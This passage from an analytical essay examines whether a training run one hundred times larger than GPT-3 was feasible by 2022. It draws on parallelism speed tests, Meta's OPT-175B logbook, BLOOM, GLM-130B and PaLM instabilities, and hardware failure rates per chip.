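The combined method can still be slow if the numbers of slices and stages are poorly chosen. In tests on 64 A100s, a model with about 162 billion parameters trained fastest with eight slices, the number of chips in a host. Poor combinations ran at as little as half that speed, despite the fast network. Other details mattered less. Merging small operations so that chips read and wrote memory less often made the GPT-3-sized model train 19% faster, and spreading transfers over all of a host's network cards increased speed by up to 11%.

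A twofold loss matters to the 2020 claim mainly because it raises the cost, and Jones's $1bn was enough to cover that. But the loss also means a company with the right hardware could not expect good results from the first arrangement it tried.

Selene's network was unusual, with 850 switches connecting its hosts. During the trillion-parameter test, Narayanan and colleagues measured traffic between two halves of the cluster at 892 GB/s for communication between pipeline stages and 12.9 TB/s for averaging gradients. They warned that slower links between hosts, or a way of dividing the model that sends more data, would hurt scaling. The 52% figure is therefore evidence about clusters built for this purpose, and a company with the same number of A100s on a cheaper network had no reason to expect the same result.

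### Speeds reached with finished models

Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, by combining DeepSpeed's pipeline and data parallelism with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports step times for three cluster sizes, with 1,920 passages per batch. On the smallest cluster, with 2,240 A100s, a step took 60.1 seconds and each chip ran at 126 trillion operations per second, or 40% of peak. On the largest, with 3,360 A100s, a step took 44.4 seconds and each chip ran at 113 trillion operations per second, or 36% of peak.

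Those figures allow a check on the pipeline formula. With the model split into 35 stages, eight copies on 2,240 chips would process 240 microbatches each, and the formula gives an idle share of 12%. On 3,360 chips, twelve copies would process 160 each, and the idle share rises to 18%. The extra idle time alone would slow each chip by about 6%. Smith and colleagues measured a 10% slowdown, so the calculations were a reasonable but slightly optimistic guide.

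The speeds are well below the 52% utilisation that Narayanan and colleagues had measured for a model of the same size on 2,520 chips of the same supercomputer. The step times imply that the 40% also includes repeated forward passes, and that utilisation was about 30% excluding them.

Four months later, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) described two software changes that closed this gap. Chips repeat only the part of attention that needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and they divide more of the remaining activations among the slices. For the 530-billion-parameter model, repeated work fell to 1.6% of the arithmetic. On 2,240 of Selene's A100s, a step with 2,240 passages took 39 seconds, and utilisation reached 54% without counting repeated work. This was 1.8 times as many passages per second as the same number of chips had processed for Megatron-Turing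 NLG.

Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two large groups. Each group held copies of the model, and only data parallelism connected the groups. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, describe this as the largest TPU system anyone had used for training. They report 57.8% utilisation, including repeated work, and call it the highest so far for language models at this scale.

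| Source | Parameters | Chips | Utilisation, all arithmetic | Utilisation, useful work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 1 trillion (speed test) | 3,072 A100s | 52% | 39% |
| Smith and colleagues | 530 billion (finished model) | 2,240 A100s | 40% | 30% |
| *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* | 530 billion (speed test) | 2,240 A100s | 55% | 54% |
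| Narang and Chowdhery | 540 billion (finished model) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 58% | – |

### What a speed test leaves out

One training step of the trillion-parameter model took about 100 seconds. Measuring the speed requires only a handful of steps, whereas the 84-day run would have needed about 71,500. Narayanan and colleagues did not report training the model, so their test cannot show whether it would have learned anything.

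Their software carries out the same updates as a single enormous chip would, so dividing the model should not in itself have harmed learning. The batch of 6.3 million tokens was also slightly below the critical size of about 6.9 million that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for 450 billion tokens. These indirect reassurances don't rule out instability caused by the model's size, and a utilisation figure would not necessarily reveal it. PaLM's figure, for instance, does not reflect its loss spikes.

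Short tests also miss most hardware failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job on 100,000 GPUs at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 3,000 equally reliable chips would have one about every ten hours. A team could easily finish a speed test without seeing a failure, but would see around 200 over 84 days. Narayanan and colleagues did measure how quickly Selene could save checkpoints. The trillion-parameter model's checkpoint took up 13.8 TB, which the storage system could write in a minute or two at their reported speeds. Again, a company would have needed similarly fast storage to match this.

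Nvidia released the code for both Megatron-LM papers, which made these obstacles easier for other companies to overcome. Microsoft used the first version in 2020 to train Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model. Shoeybi and colleagues had designed their method to need only a few added communication steps in ordinary PyTorch code, whereas GPipe, by their account, required engineers to rewrite the model. After April 2021, a company with enough money and chips could download working software for training across thousands of GPUs. It no longer had to invent the methods, though it still had to adapt the code to its own cluster and cope with failures.

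The public release of this software supports the 2020 claim more than it weakens it. If each laboratory had needed years to write its own, the obstacle would have kept slowing newcomers, but because the code was shared, the delay happened largely once. Release also made a sudden jump somewhat easier, since a rich company that had done none of this work could start from the best public version.

### From 3,000 chips to 100,000

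By April 2021, Nvidia had shown that about 3,000 chips could work on one model at a good speed. A year later, PaLM's completed training run had used 6,144 chips. These results are strong evidence that a few thousand chips could be used together, and Nvidia's came with nine of Jones's 18 months left. But a hundredfold run in three months would have taken about 39,000 A100s, and all of Selene had 4,480. None of these tests came near 39,000 chips, let alone the 500,000 at the top of Jones's range.

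Later systems show that the methods could scale further. In November 2026, *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* reported 13.0 exaFLOP/s, or 13 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The model was a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, of which each token used only about 130 billion. With four times as many chips as the 2021 test, the cluster did about 35 times as much useful arithmetic per second. At that rate, the arithmetic for the hundredfold run would take about four weeks.

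Much of the gain came from hardware. The new chips are far faster, partly because they can multiply 8-bit numbers. Fast links connect them in groups of 72, and links between groups carry 100 GB/s per chip. Selene had groups of eight and 25 GB/s per chip. Software still matters. In the same paper, a competing version of sharding lost about a fifth of its speed per chip on one model when going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, while the new method lost 2%.

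Like the 2021 result, this is a speed test. Its batch held about 100 million tokens. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, that batch size would suit a run on about 130 trillion tokens, if the formula holds that far beyond the models used to derive it. Nvidia's engineers checked separately how well smaller models learned. They trained one with 31.6 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with the new method, and again with an older one, and the loss on held-out text differed by 0.16% on average.

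Real runs can still fall well short of such speeds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a utilisation of 21% for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart.

Failures cause a smaller loss than that until clusters become very large. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on productive training. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, the ordinary synchronous method breaks down. After each failure, all the GPUs have to stop, reconnect and reload the checkpoint, which takes up to 10 minutes. Setting up the connections alone takes about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44%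 of the time.

At 39,000 chips, the hundredfold run is much closer to the size that worked. That makes a permanent barrier unlikely, but Meta's engineers reached these figures only after extensive work on speeding up restarts and finding faulty machines, and nobody could have taken that progress for granted in 2020. By the same arithmetic, 18-minute restarts on 100,000 chips would leave no time for training.

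Salpekar and colleagues propose stopping only the copy of the model that contains the broken chip, while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stoppage to 3 minutes, which they estimate raises productive time to 80%. They tested the effect on learning with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

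## The OPT-175B logbook

Only teams that trained a model to the end and kept notes can provide evidence about what goes wrong over weeks of training, and Meta published an unusually full set of notes. Its researchers trained OPT-175B, a language model with as many parameters as GPT-3, between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. In May 2022 they released it with a 114-page logbook written by the engineers on duty. Jones had named Facebook, as Meta was then called, among the companies he expected to attempt something 100 times larger than GPT-3. The 18 months in his forecast ended in January 2022, the month the run finished.

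### A small team and a rented cluster

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, set out to match GPT-3 and let outside researchers study the result. (This is Susan Zhang, not the Zhang whose group measured critical batch sizes.) They kept GPT-3's 96 layers and its 300 billion tokens of training. They published the logbook to show how much computing the model took and how much human work was needed when the machines or the training became unstable. They thought other teams usually left this out, probably because testing each mid-run change separately was too expensive. They also wanted to show the gap between a carbon estimate for a run without failures and one for the whole project. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) gives much the same reasons, including the "human overhead".

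*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a set of notes on a talk Zhang gave about the project, puts the team at five engineers, while a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, counts nine people in the logbook. Zhang later explained that many others had helped but that the core team was five. They had three months and 1,024 A100s, rented from a cloud provider, apparently Microsoft's Azure. They had no operations staff of their own, only the provider's support engineers. The run used 992 chips, or 124 hosts, which left four hosts as spares.

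Meta AI's team divided the model using full sharding and eight-way tensor parallelism from Nvidia's public Megatron-LM code, without pipeline parallelism. Each chip reached up to 147 trillion operations per second, which Meta AI called about 17% faster than Nvidia's published results on similar hardware. The 17% is consistent with a comparison to the 126 trillion reported for Megatron-Turing NLG, but Nvidia's 2021 speed test had already reached 140 trillion with a model the size of GPT-3. By late 2021, five people could get a good speed from about 1,000 chips, largely with existing software.

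At that speed the team expected to need 33 days of uninterrupted training, which left about two months for preparation and mishaps.

### Ten false starts

The team spent the first month on about ten failed attempts, which Zhang described in talks in December 2022 and March 2023. Her laboratory trained models with different settings from those OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia had published, and the team did not know which settings would work for a model this size.

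Run 1 used the laboratory's settings and went poorly. In run 2 the engineers raised the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, to keep the numbers in the model from growing too large. The loss soon stopped improving. In run 3 they moved closer to GPT-3's recipe, clipping the gradient at a length of 1.0 and changing two of Adam's constants. One controls how quickly old gradients fade from the running average v. They lowered it from 0.98 to 0.95, so the average covered roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 50. They also raised the tiny number that Adam adds to √v from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which limits the updates to parameters whose recent gradients are close to zero.

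The team then found a bug in the code for tensor parallelism. In run 4 they went back to older code and the original weight decay, and in run 5 they changed the weight decay again and lengthened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from zero. They did not have a working fix until run 6. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes based partly on the logbook, points out that some of the earlier tuning was therefore wasted. They made more adjustments in runs 7 to 9. In run 10 they doubled the batch size to 4 million tokens, saw no difference and returned to 2 million.

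An error in preparing the training text had also inserted extra escape characters, such as backslashes, and the models lowered their loss by learning to predict those instead of learning language. The engineers dropped parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, after finding that those parts made sudden jumps in the gradient more likely at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale.

The bug and the stray characters were ordinary mistakes that had little to do with scale. A careful test on a single host could probably have caught the bug. The settings were a harder problem, because the only conclusive test was a long run of the full model, and the team had time for at most one.

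### Runs 11 and 12

Run 11, in early November, was the first serious attempt at the full model, and it became unstable within a few hundred steps. The peak learning rate was 0.0003, five times GPT-3's, so the engineers cut it to 0.000075. They lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1.0. They also tried skipping batches with unusually large gradients, changed the weight decay and Adam's constants again, and turned clipping off and back on.

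By the tenth restart they were rewriting the arithmetic. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers, A and B, and scales the product by a factor n. The engineers used the identity

n × (A · B) = (√n × A) · (√n × B)

The result is the same, but because n is less than 1, shrinking A and B first keeps the intermediate numbers smaller. They also replaced the nonlinear function inside each layer, which contained a cubed term, with a simpler one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training then continued, but they could not tell whether the model was learning anything.

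In mid-November the team gave up on run 11. They had about six weeks left in the year, and they needed at least 33 days for training and wanted time to evaluate the model. For run 12 they stopped experimenting and copied the settings of GPT-3 and Megatron-LM as closely as they could. Those settings were consistent with each other, and there was some evidence that they worked for large models.

| Setting | GPT-3 | Run 11, at the start | Run 12, at the start | Run 12, after changes |
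|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.00012 | as low as 0.00003 |
| Clipping threshold | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adam's constant for v | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Run 12 produced the finished model after 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The team had fallen back on settings that others had published for a model of this size. In 2020, no one had published settings for a model 100 times larger, so Run 12's success is weak evidence of how a company would have fared in training one then.

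### Failing hosts

Hardware trouble began at once in run 12, whose restarts the engineers numbered in order (12.05 is the fifth). Of the first 17 attempts, six hit errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Two lost a GPU, two hung, one failed in the library that exchanges data between chips, and one became slow for no clear reason. A hang can be worse than a crash because it leaves no error message identifying which of the 124 hosts is at fault.

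Zhang and colleagues report that over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 hosts. The cluster used only 124 hosts at a time, so the number of removals came close to the number of hosts in use, though some hosts may have been removed more than once. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the software automatically restarted the job at least 70 times. They inferred this number by subtracting the manual restarts from the hosts removed, which assumes that each restart removed about one host.

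For a manual restart, the engineers paused training and ran diagnostic tests on the hosts. They removed any failing hosts from the pool, replaced them with spares and resumed from the last checkpoint. A program called Slurm tracked which hosts were working, idle or "draining", meaning temporarily out of service because of a suspected fault. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes terse entries from the logbook: "Node failure at ~1950 steps", "We need to swap out 68.", "Node down - requeue for 12.52a".

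The cloud provider caused some of the trouble. While trying to replace the spare hosts, it "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster," according to a logbook entry quoted by a reader in a Hacker News discussion that nharada opened.

The manual and automatic restarts total at least 105, or one every 13 or 14 hours. Other figures are broadly consistent. *Unicron* (2024), a paper on recovering from failures, puts the typical rate for 128 GPUs at one to seven failures a week and likens this to Meta's experience with OPT, where restarts averaged about one and a half a week per 128 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period. That rate is higher than the run's average, but the count includes causes other than hardware.

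A restart every 13 hours is a nuisance for a team with 992 chips. The hundredfold run would have needed about 39,000 A100s and, at the same failure rate per chip, would have stopped about every 20 minutes. Somebody would have had to restart it by hand about once an hour, day and night. No team could have worked that way, so a company would first have had to automate the diagnosis, shorten the restarts and remove bad machines before the run.

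The extrapolation may overstate how often the hardware would fail. Meta's later job on 100,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes, which is less than half as many failures per chip. Even at that rate, 39,000 chips would have a failure about every 46 minutes. The failure rate is the logbook's strongest evidence against a scale-up within months, because a company could have bought the chips without having any of the software to keep them running.

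### Numbers too large for the format

The other recurring problem was instability in the model itself, which involved the way the software stored numbers. The software kept the parameters in a 16-bit format called FP16, in which the largest number is 65,504 and anything much below 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. Many gradients are smaller than that, so the software multiplied the loss by a factor S before the backward pass, which made every gradient S times larger, and then divided the gradients by S before the update.

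S, called the loss scalar, changes during training. If a gradient overflows (becomes too large for the format), the software skips that step and lowers S. After a stretch without overflows, it raises S again. Occasional dips are normal, but when S falls towards zero, gradients are overflowing no matter how much the software shrinks them, and the smaller ones are being rounded to zero.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss scalar tended to crash to zero and the norm of the last layer's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares) tended to grow rapidly. This correlation does not show which change caused the others.

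After a divergence, the engineers' rule was to go back to a checkpoint where the loss scalar was still at least 1 and after which the activation norm would fall instead of growing without limit. They then resumed training at a lower learning rate, which usually worked. Early in the run, they also cut the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3.

Other remedies worked less well. Resetting the loss scalar helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Switching to a newer version of Megatron-LM sped up training and slowed the growth of the activations, which suggests some of the instability came from the software.

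The strangest episode was an attempt to replace Adam in the middle of the run with stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the simplest optimizer, which just moves each parameter against its gradient. The engineers tried to get the effect without changing the code. The size of Adam's move is η · m / (√v + ε). If ε is 100 instead of a tiny number, √v hardly matters. If the running average m keeps no memory of earlier steps, it equals the current gradient g. Making the learning rate η 100 times larger then cancels the 100 in the denominator and leaves

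θ ← θ − η · g

which is SGD. After six attempts, 12.35 to 12.40, they discovered that the setting for m had never taken effect, so the results meant nothing. Attempt 12.41 used real SGD. The loss soon stopped improving, and they went back to Adam.

Zhang thought afterwards that the learning rate for SGD had probably been too low, and a rough calculation supports this. Clipping the gradient to a length of 0.3 across 175 billion parameters limits a typical component to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Adam compensates for such small gradients by dividing by √v, but SGD doesn't, so at the same learning rate SGD would move a typical parameter about a million times less.

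From attempt 12.42 onwards, the engineers mostly kept restarting the run and lowering the learning rate. They cut its peak from 0.00009 to 0.00006, the value OpenAI had used, then to 0.000054 and 0.00004. In attempt 12.51 they raised it back to 0.00006 but soon had to lower it again, and by 12.53 it was 0.00003.

Some of this trouble was avoidable. The A100 also supports bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is less precise than FP16 but covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so gradients hardly ever overflow or vanish. According to Teague, the team's failure to use it was an oversight. Bfloat16 would have removed the need for the fragile loss scalar, though it would not have prevented every sudden jump in the loss.

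It is also unclear how much of the instability came from size. Asked at Stanford at what size models become unstable, Zhang was unsure and guessed around 70 billion parameters. Her team also trained a 66-billion-parameter model, which Teague notes was even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one. If instability simply grew with parameter count, the smaller model should have been easier to train.

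### The price of the interruptions

The finished run took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This is more than GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ mainly because it includes the forward passes that the chips repeated to save memory. At the top speed, the cluster could do

992 chips × 147 trillion FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP per day

so an uninterrupted run would have taken about 34 days, close to the 33 the team had planned for. The dates in the logbook span 63 days, while Zhang gives the length as 56. The missing week may be run 11, which the team abandoned. Either way, training took between 1.6 and 1.9 times as long as it would have without trouble.

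The survey that counted the interruptions gives a higher figure for the loss, 56% of the total time. That would leave only about 25 days of real training in a 56-day run, and the chips would have had to run at 200 trillion operations per second, well above their best reported speed. The 25-day figure comes from leaving the repeated forward passes out of the total computation while including them in the speed. When both numbers treat these passes the same way, the loss is 39% of 56 days or 46% of 63 days.

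These percentages may still overstate the time lost to interruptions, because Zhang and colleagues give 147 trillion operations per second per chip as the highest speed they reached. If the usual speed was nearer 130 trillion, an uninterrupted run would have taken 39 days, and some of the time counted as lost would have been spent training more slowly. Over the 56 days, each chip averaged about 66 trillion useful operations per second, 21% of its theoretical peak.

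The failed attempts took additional time. The team had the cluster for three months and needed 34 days of it for the final model, so on the broadest count the project took nearly three times as long as a perfect run. Another reader in the Hacker News discussion said that a well-resourced team did not get full use of its hardware until more than halfway through the project. The paper gives a narrower estimate of the overhead, based on carbon emissions, in which including downtime, test runs and the smaller comparison models roughly doubles the total.

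The logbook also allows a rough estimate in dollars. The engineers wrote, "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged". If that is the price of the whole cluster, it comes to about $2.44 per chip per hour, a believable rate for renting A100s. The final run would then have cost $3.4m to $3.8m, including $1.3m to $1.7m for lost time. Three months of the cluster would have cost about $5.5m.

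Even with the failures and false starts, Meta's computing for OPT-175B cost about the $5m that Jones had assumed for a single trouble-free run of GPT-3, because newer chips offset the waste. A run a hundred times larger, with the same rate of losses, would have cost around $550m, well within Jones's $1bn. The troubles of OPT-175B are therefore very weak evidence against the claim that enough money was available.

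### Two readings

Readers of the logbook disagreed about how remarkable it was. One commenter called it "DevOps: Nightmare Edition" (DevOps is the work of keeping software and servers running). Another thought the failures were normal for a high-performance cluster, and compared such machines to Formula 1 cars, which give up reliability for speed.

There is a good case for the first view. People kept the run going by watching it around the clock and using their judgement to intervene. Zhang said at Stanford that they had no reliable way to tell whether a problem came from a bug, a setting or a broken chip, and had to find out by trial and error. The abstract of that talk, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, says the experiments will look "rather haphazard" because there was too little computing time to test every choice. At one point the engineers made six attempts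 with an optimizer they had not actually switched on. They might have ended up with nothing if the deadline had been tighter or they had guessed worse in mid-November.

Even so, five engineers finished the model about four months after forming the team, on rented machines and without operations staff. By their own tests, it roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks. Their worst setbacks delayed them by days or weeks, and none required a scientific discovery to overcome.

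At the size of GPT-3, the second reading seems better, because the time and money lost to the obstacles were small for a large company. That reading is less safe for a model 100 times larger. Hardware failures increase with the number of chips, so engineers can predict them and prepare, but they have no comparable rule for how a larger model will behave. Teague reports that the hardest problems appeared only at scale and were difficult to reproduce in smaller runs, and @Scale, an engineering conference, likewise lists the limits of small experiments among the topics of Zhang's talk there. These are the kind of problem that would force companies to scale up in stages. But the 66-billion-parameter model was less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one, so trouble may not rise steadily with size.

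The circumstances also make the run an imperfect guide to the problems other teams would have had. The largest ordinary dense model Meta's researchers had previously trained had 13 billion parameters, so this was a thirteenfold step. They had also trained a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but such a model uses only a fraction of them on each token. The A100 was new to the team, and they were surprised by how its best settings differed from the V100's. A team on its second such run would have known about the number format and the learning rate from the start. Meta AI hoped that publishing the notes would spare newcomers some of these mistakes. Zhang doubted that all of the experience would last, since much of what her team had learned about failing A100s would have to be relearned on the H100.

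Companies also choose which logbooks to publish, and they have much more reason to release candid notes about a struggle that ended well than about a model they abandoned. One successful run therefore cannot show how often such projects fail. It also cannot show that Meta's difficulties were typical, because teams with smoother runs may have had less to write down.

The logbook also does not show why Meta had not attempted a far larger model by January 2022. The company gave this project five engineers and perhaps $5.5m of computing, about half a percent of the sum Jones had in mind. OPT-175B's troubles show what a project a hundred times larger would have had to overcome, but Meta had not attempted such a project and failed because of them.

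## Records of other large training runs

Meta's logbook covers a single run, which may have been unusually troubled or just unusually well documented. Other teams trained models of similar size in 2022, and their records help separate bad luck from the difficulties that come with scale. The closest match is BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters to OPT's 175 billion and was trained on the same kind of chip a few months later.

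### BLOOM and the failed trials before it

BigScience, an open research collaboration of more than 1,200 people, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. The run used 384 A100s in 48 hosts, with four more hosts (32 chips) as spares. When the run started on 11 March 2022, BigScience (2022) expected it to take three to four months, and it took about three and a half.

BigScience had much less trouble with hardware than Meta did. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of training on average, according to *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and supplied more than half a dozen full-time staff to the project. After a crash, the job continued on a spare host while administrators replaced the faulty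 GPU. Even two failures a week would waste less than 2% of the time. The longest stoppages, several of which lasted 5 to 10 hours, came from other faults, such as full disks and a PyTorch bug that sometimes left processes waiting for each other indefinitely.

A rough calculation suggests how little time the run lost overall. BLOOM read about 366 billion tokens, and each chip ran at about 150 trillion operations per second. If that speed includes repeated forward passes, as Nvidia's figures do, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six, and uninterrupted training would have taken

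(8 × 176 billion × 366 billion) / (384 × 150 trillion) ≈ 8.9 million seconds, or 104 days

Three and a half months is about 107 days, so the run lost only a few percent of its time. OPT-175B took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as it would have without interruptions. BLOOM's loss spiked only once and soon recovered. One person could usually watch the run alone, and because the team had members in both Europe and western Canada, nobody had to be on call at night.

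Before the smooth run, the collaboration spent several months in 2021 trying to train a model with 104 billion parameters on V100s. Hugging Face calls that attempt "a complete failure". The loss jumped and did not recover, and when the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, the run usually failed again later. They adjusted Adam's constants, the weight decay and the gradient clipping, much as Meta's team did, but none of these changes helped. They also tried rearranging the attention arithmetic as Meta did in run 11.

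At first the trials could not get past a few thousand steps. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, trace this to the model's starting values. Before training, the software fills the model's matrices with random numbers, and Megatron-LM's default gave them a standard deviation of 0.02. When a layer multiplies h inputs by random numbers with standard deviation σ and adds up the results, the sum is typically σ√h times the size of an input. In a model that represents each token by 1,600 numbers, that factor is 0.8. In one as wide as BLOOM, with 14,336, it is 2.4, so the numbers more than double with each multiplication unless another part of the network shrinks them again. The team switched to a formula from Megatron-Turing NLG:

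σ = √(1/(3h))

This formula gives 0.00482 for BLOOM and keeps the factor at about 0.58 regardless of the model's width. A trial with a narrow model would not have revealed the problem. *Transformers without Tears*, a 2019 paper that the team also consulted, gives a similar formula and might have alerted them to it.

The number format caused separate problems. The 104-billion-parameter trials used FP16, which also caused problems for OPT-175B, and BigScience blamed it for the loss spikes from which training never recovered. BLOOM used bfloat16 instead, which its A100s supported. A Microsoft engineer wrote an optimizer for bfloat16 shortly before training began, and the team was fixing bugs in it until the run started.

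By then the team had changed the number format, the starting values and the way the model represents word order. They had also added a step that rescales the output of the embedding layer, where the model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Because they made these changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. *BLOOM* credits bfloat16 and suggests that the rescaling step may have been unnecessary, while Bekman and Foreman think the smaller starting values were crucial too.

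BigScience's trials are the best-documented case of a large run that failed, and they bear directly on whether the chips available in 2020 were usable. A company with V100s would have been limited to FP16. It might still have succeeded, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, but BigScience failed with a model only 60% as large as GPT-3.

BLOOM's preparation also took far longer than its training. Some faults appeared only when the team started using all 48 hosts. The program hung until the engineers turned off a feature that lets the main program run ahead of the GPUs, then hung again until they split the optimizer's data into smaller groups. Hugging Face describes the two months before the launch as the hardest part and thanks its outside engineering partners for 14 months of work. Matching GPT-3's size therefore took this team most of the 18 months that Jones allowed for a model 100 times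 larger. A rich company could have avoided part of the delay, such as the wait for access to A100s.

### Spikes in GLM-130B and PaLM

Few other teams had as little trouble with the loss as BigScience did in its final run. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua University, reports frequent spikes that became more common as training went on. It also lists BLOOM among the models with frequent spikes, which contradicts BigScience's own account. The two teams may have disagreed about how large a jump counts as a spike.

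The GLM team noticed that training usually collapsed a few steps after a spike in the gradient, and that the embedding layer was usually the cause. Early in training, that layer's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other layers, so the team scaled it down. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and each time the engineers stabilised it by shrinking the embedding layer's gradient further. Hardware failures stopped the run many more times.

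BigScience had found instability in the same layer and dealt with it by rescaling the output. The two teams found similar problems independently, and each developed a workable fix within a single project. This kind of instability takes months to fix the first time anyone encounters it, and much less time once the fix is public.

Google's PaLM was more than three times as large as either model, and Google's engineers never found the root cause of its loss spikes, which came at irregular intervals. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, reports roughly 20 spikes, while Bekman and Foreman write of "dozens". Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data around it, and training continued.

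The PaLM team tested whether bad data caused the spikes, in which case cleaning the text might have prevented them. They took the batches from around a spike and trained on them again from a different, earlier checkpoint, and the loss did not spike. They concluded that a spike requires a particular combination of data and model state, which makes it very hard to predict. A developer can inspect the data in advance, but has to train the model to step 50,000 to know its state at that point.

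Skipping data may work only because it slightly changes the course of training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a similar remedy on a model with 162 million parameters, skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restoring the optimizer's earlier state. This delayed the spikes but did not prevent them. PaLM's record is compatible with this result, because getting past one spike did not prevent the next. PaLM is more than 3,000 times larger, however, so its spikes may have had a different cause.

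| Model | Chips | Duration | Hardware failures | Spikes or divergences | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 56–63 days | About 105 restarts | Repeated divergences | Return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate |
| BLOOM-176B | 384 A100s | 3.5 months | 1–2 GPUs a week | 1 spike | None needed |
| GLM-130B | – | – | Many | 3 late divergences in the final run | Shrink the embedding gradient |
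| PaLM 540B | 6,144 TPU v4s | – | – | About 20 spikes | Go back about 100 steps, skip data |

OPT-175B was therefore typical in having spikes and hardware failures, but the time it lost looks unusual compared with BLOOM. All four teams finished their models, and none needed to fully understand its spikes to get past them, which gives some support to the 2020 claim. But the largest of these models had only about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and its spikes were the least understood.

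### Failures per chip

Whether hardware failures threaten a training run a hundred times larger depends on how often each chip fails and how much time each failure wastes. Later runs provide better figures for both.

In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Network switches and cables caused 35, and CPUs caused only two. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

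Dividing the failures by the number of chips and days gives a rate that is easier to compare:

Llama 3: 419 / (16,384 × 54) ≈ 0.0005 per chip per day

OPT-175B: 105 / (992 × 56 to 63) ≈ 0.0018 per chip per day

The table gives the same rates per 1,000 chips, together with those for BLOOM and for Meta's later job on 100,000 GPUs.

| Run | Failures per 1,000 chips per day | Average time between failures |
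|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B, 384 A100s | 0.4–0.7 | 3.5–7 days |
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s | 1.7–1.9 | 13–14 hours |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 H100s | 0.5 | 3 hours |
| Meta's job on 100,000 GPUs | 0.8 | 18 minutes |

The counts differ in what they include. BigScience counted broken GPUs and left out software faults, while Meta's 419 covers every unexpected interruption to Llama 3. Meta's team estimated part of the OPT figure from the number of hosts they removed. These differences could easily change a rate by half, but they probably don't explain why OPT's is three or four times Llama 3's. The type of chip doesn't explain the gap either, because BLOOM also ran on A100s only a few months after OPT and had a much lower rate. OPT's rented cluster was probably less reliable than usual.

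The table shows no sign that chips fail more often in larger clusters. As clusters grew from 384 chips to 100,000, the time between failures fell from days to minutes, but the failure rate per chip stayed within a factor of about five and did not rise steadily. Engineers could therefore have predicted roughly how often a much larger run would stop.

The time lost per failure fell much more. The OPT-175B run lost between 22 and 29 days, or an average of five to seven hours for each of its 105 restarts, though some of that time went on divergences and slow training. The Llama 3 run lost less than 10% of 54 days to 466 interruptions, or an average of under 17 minutes each. By then, Meta's engineers had automated most of the work the OPT team had done by hand.

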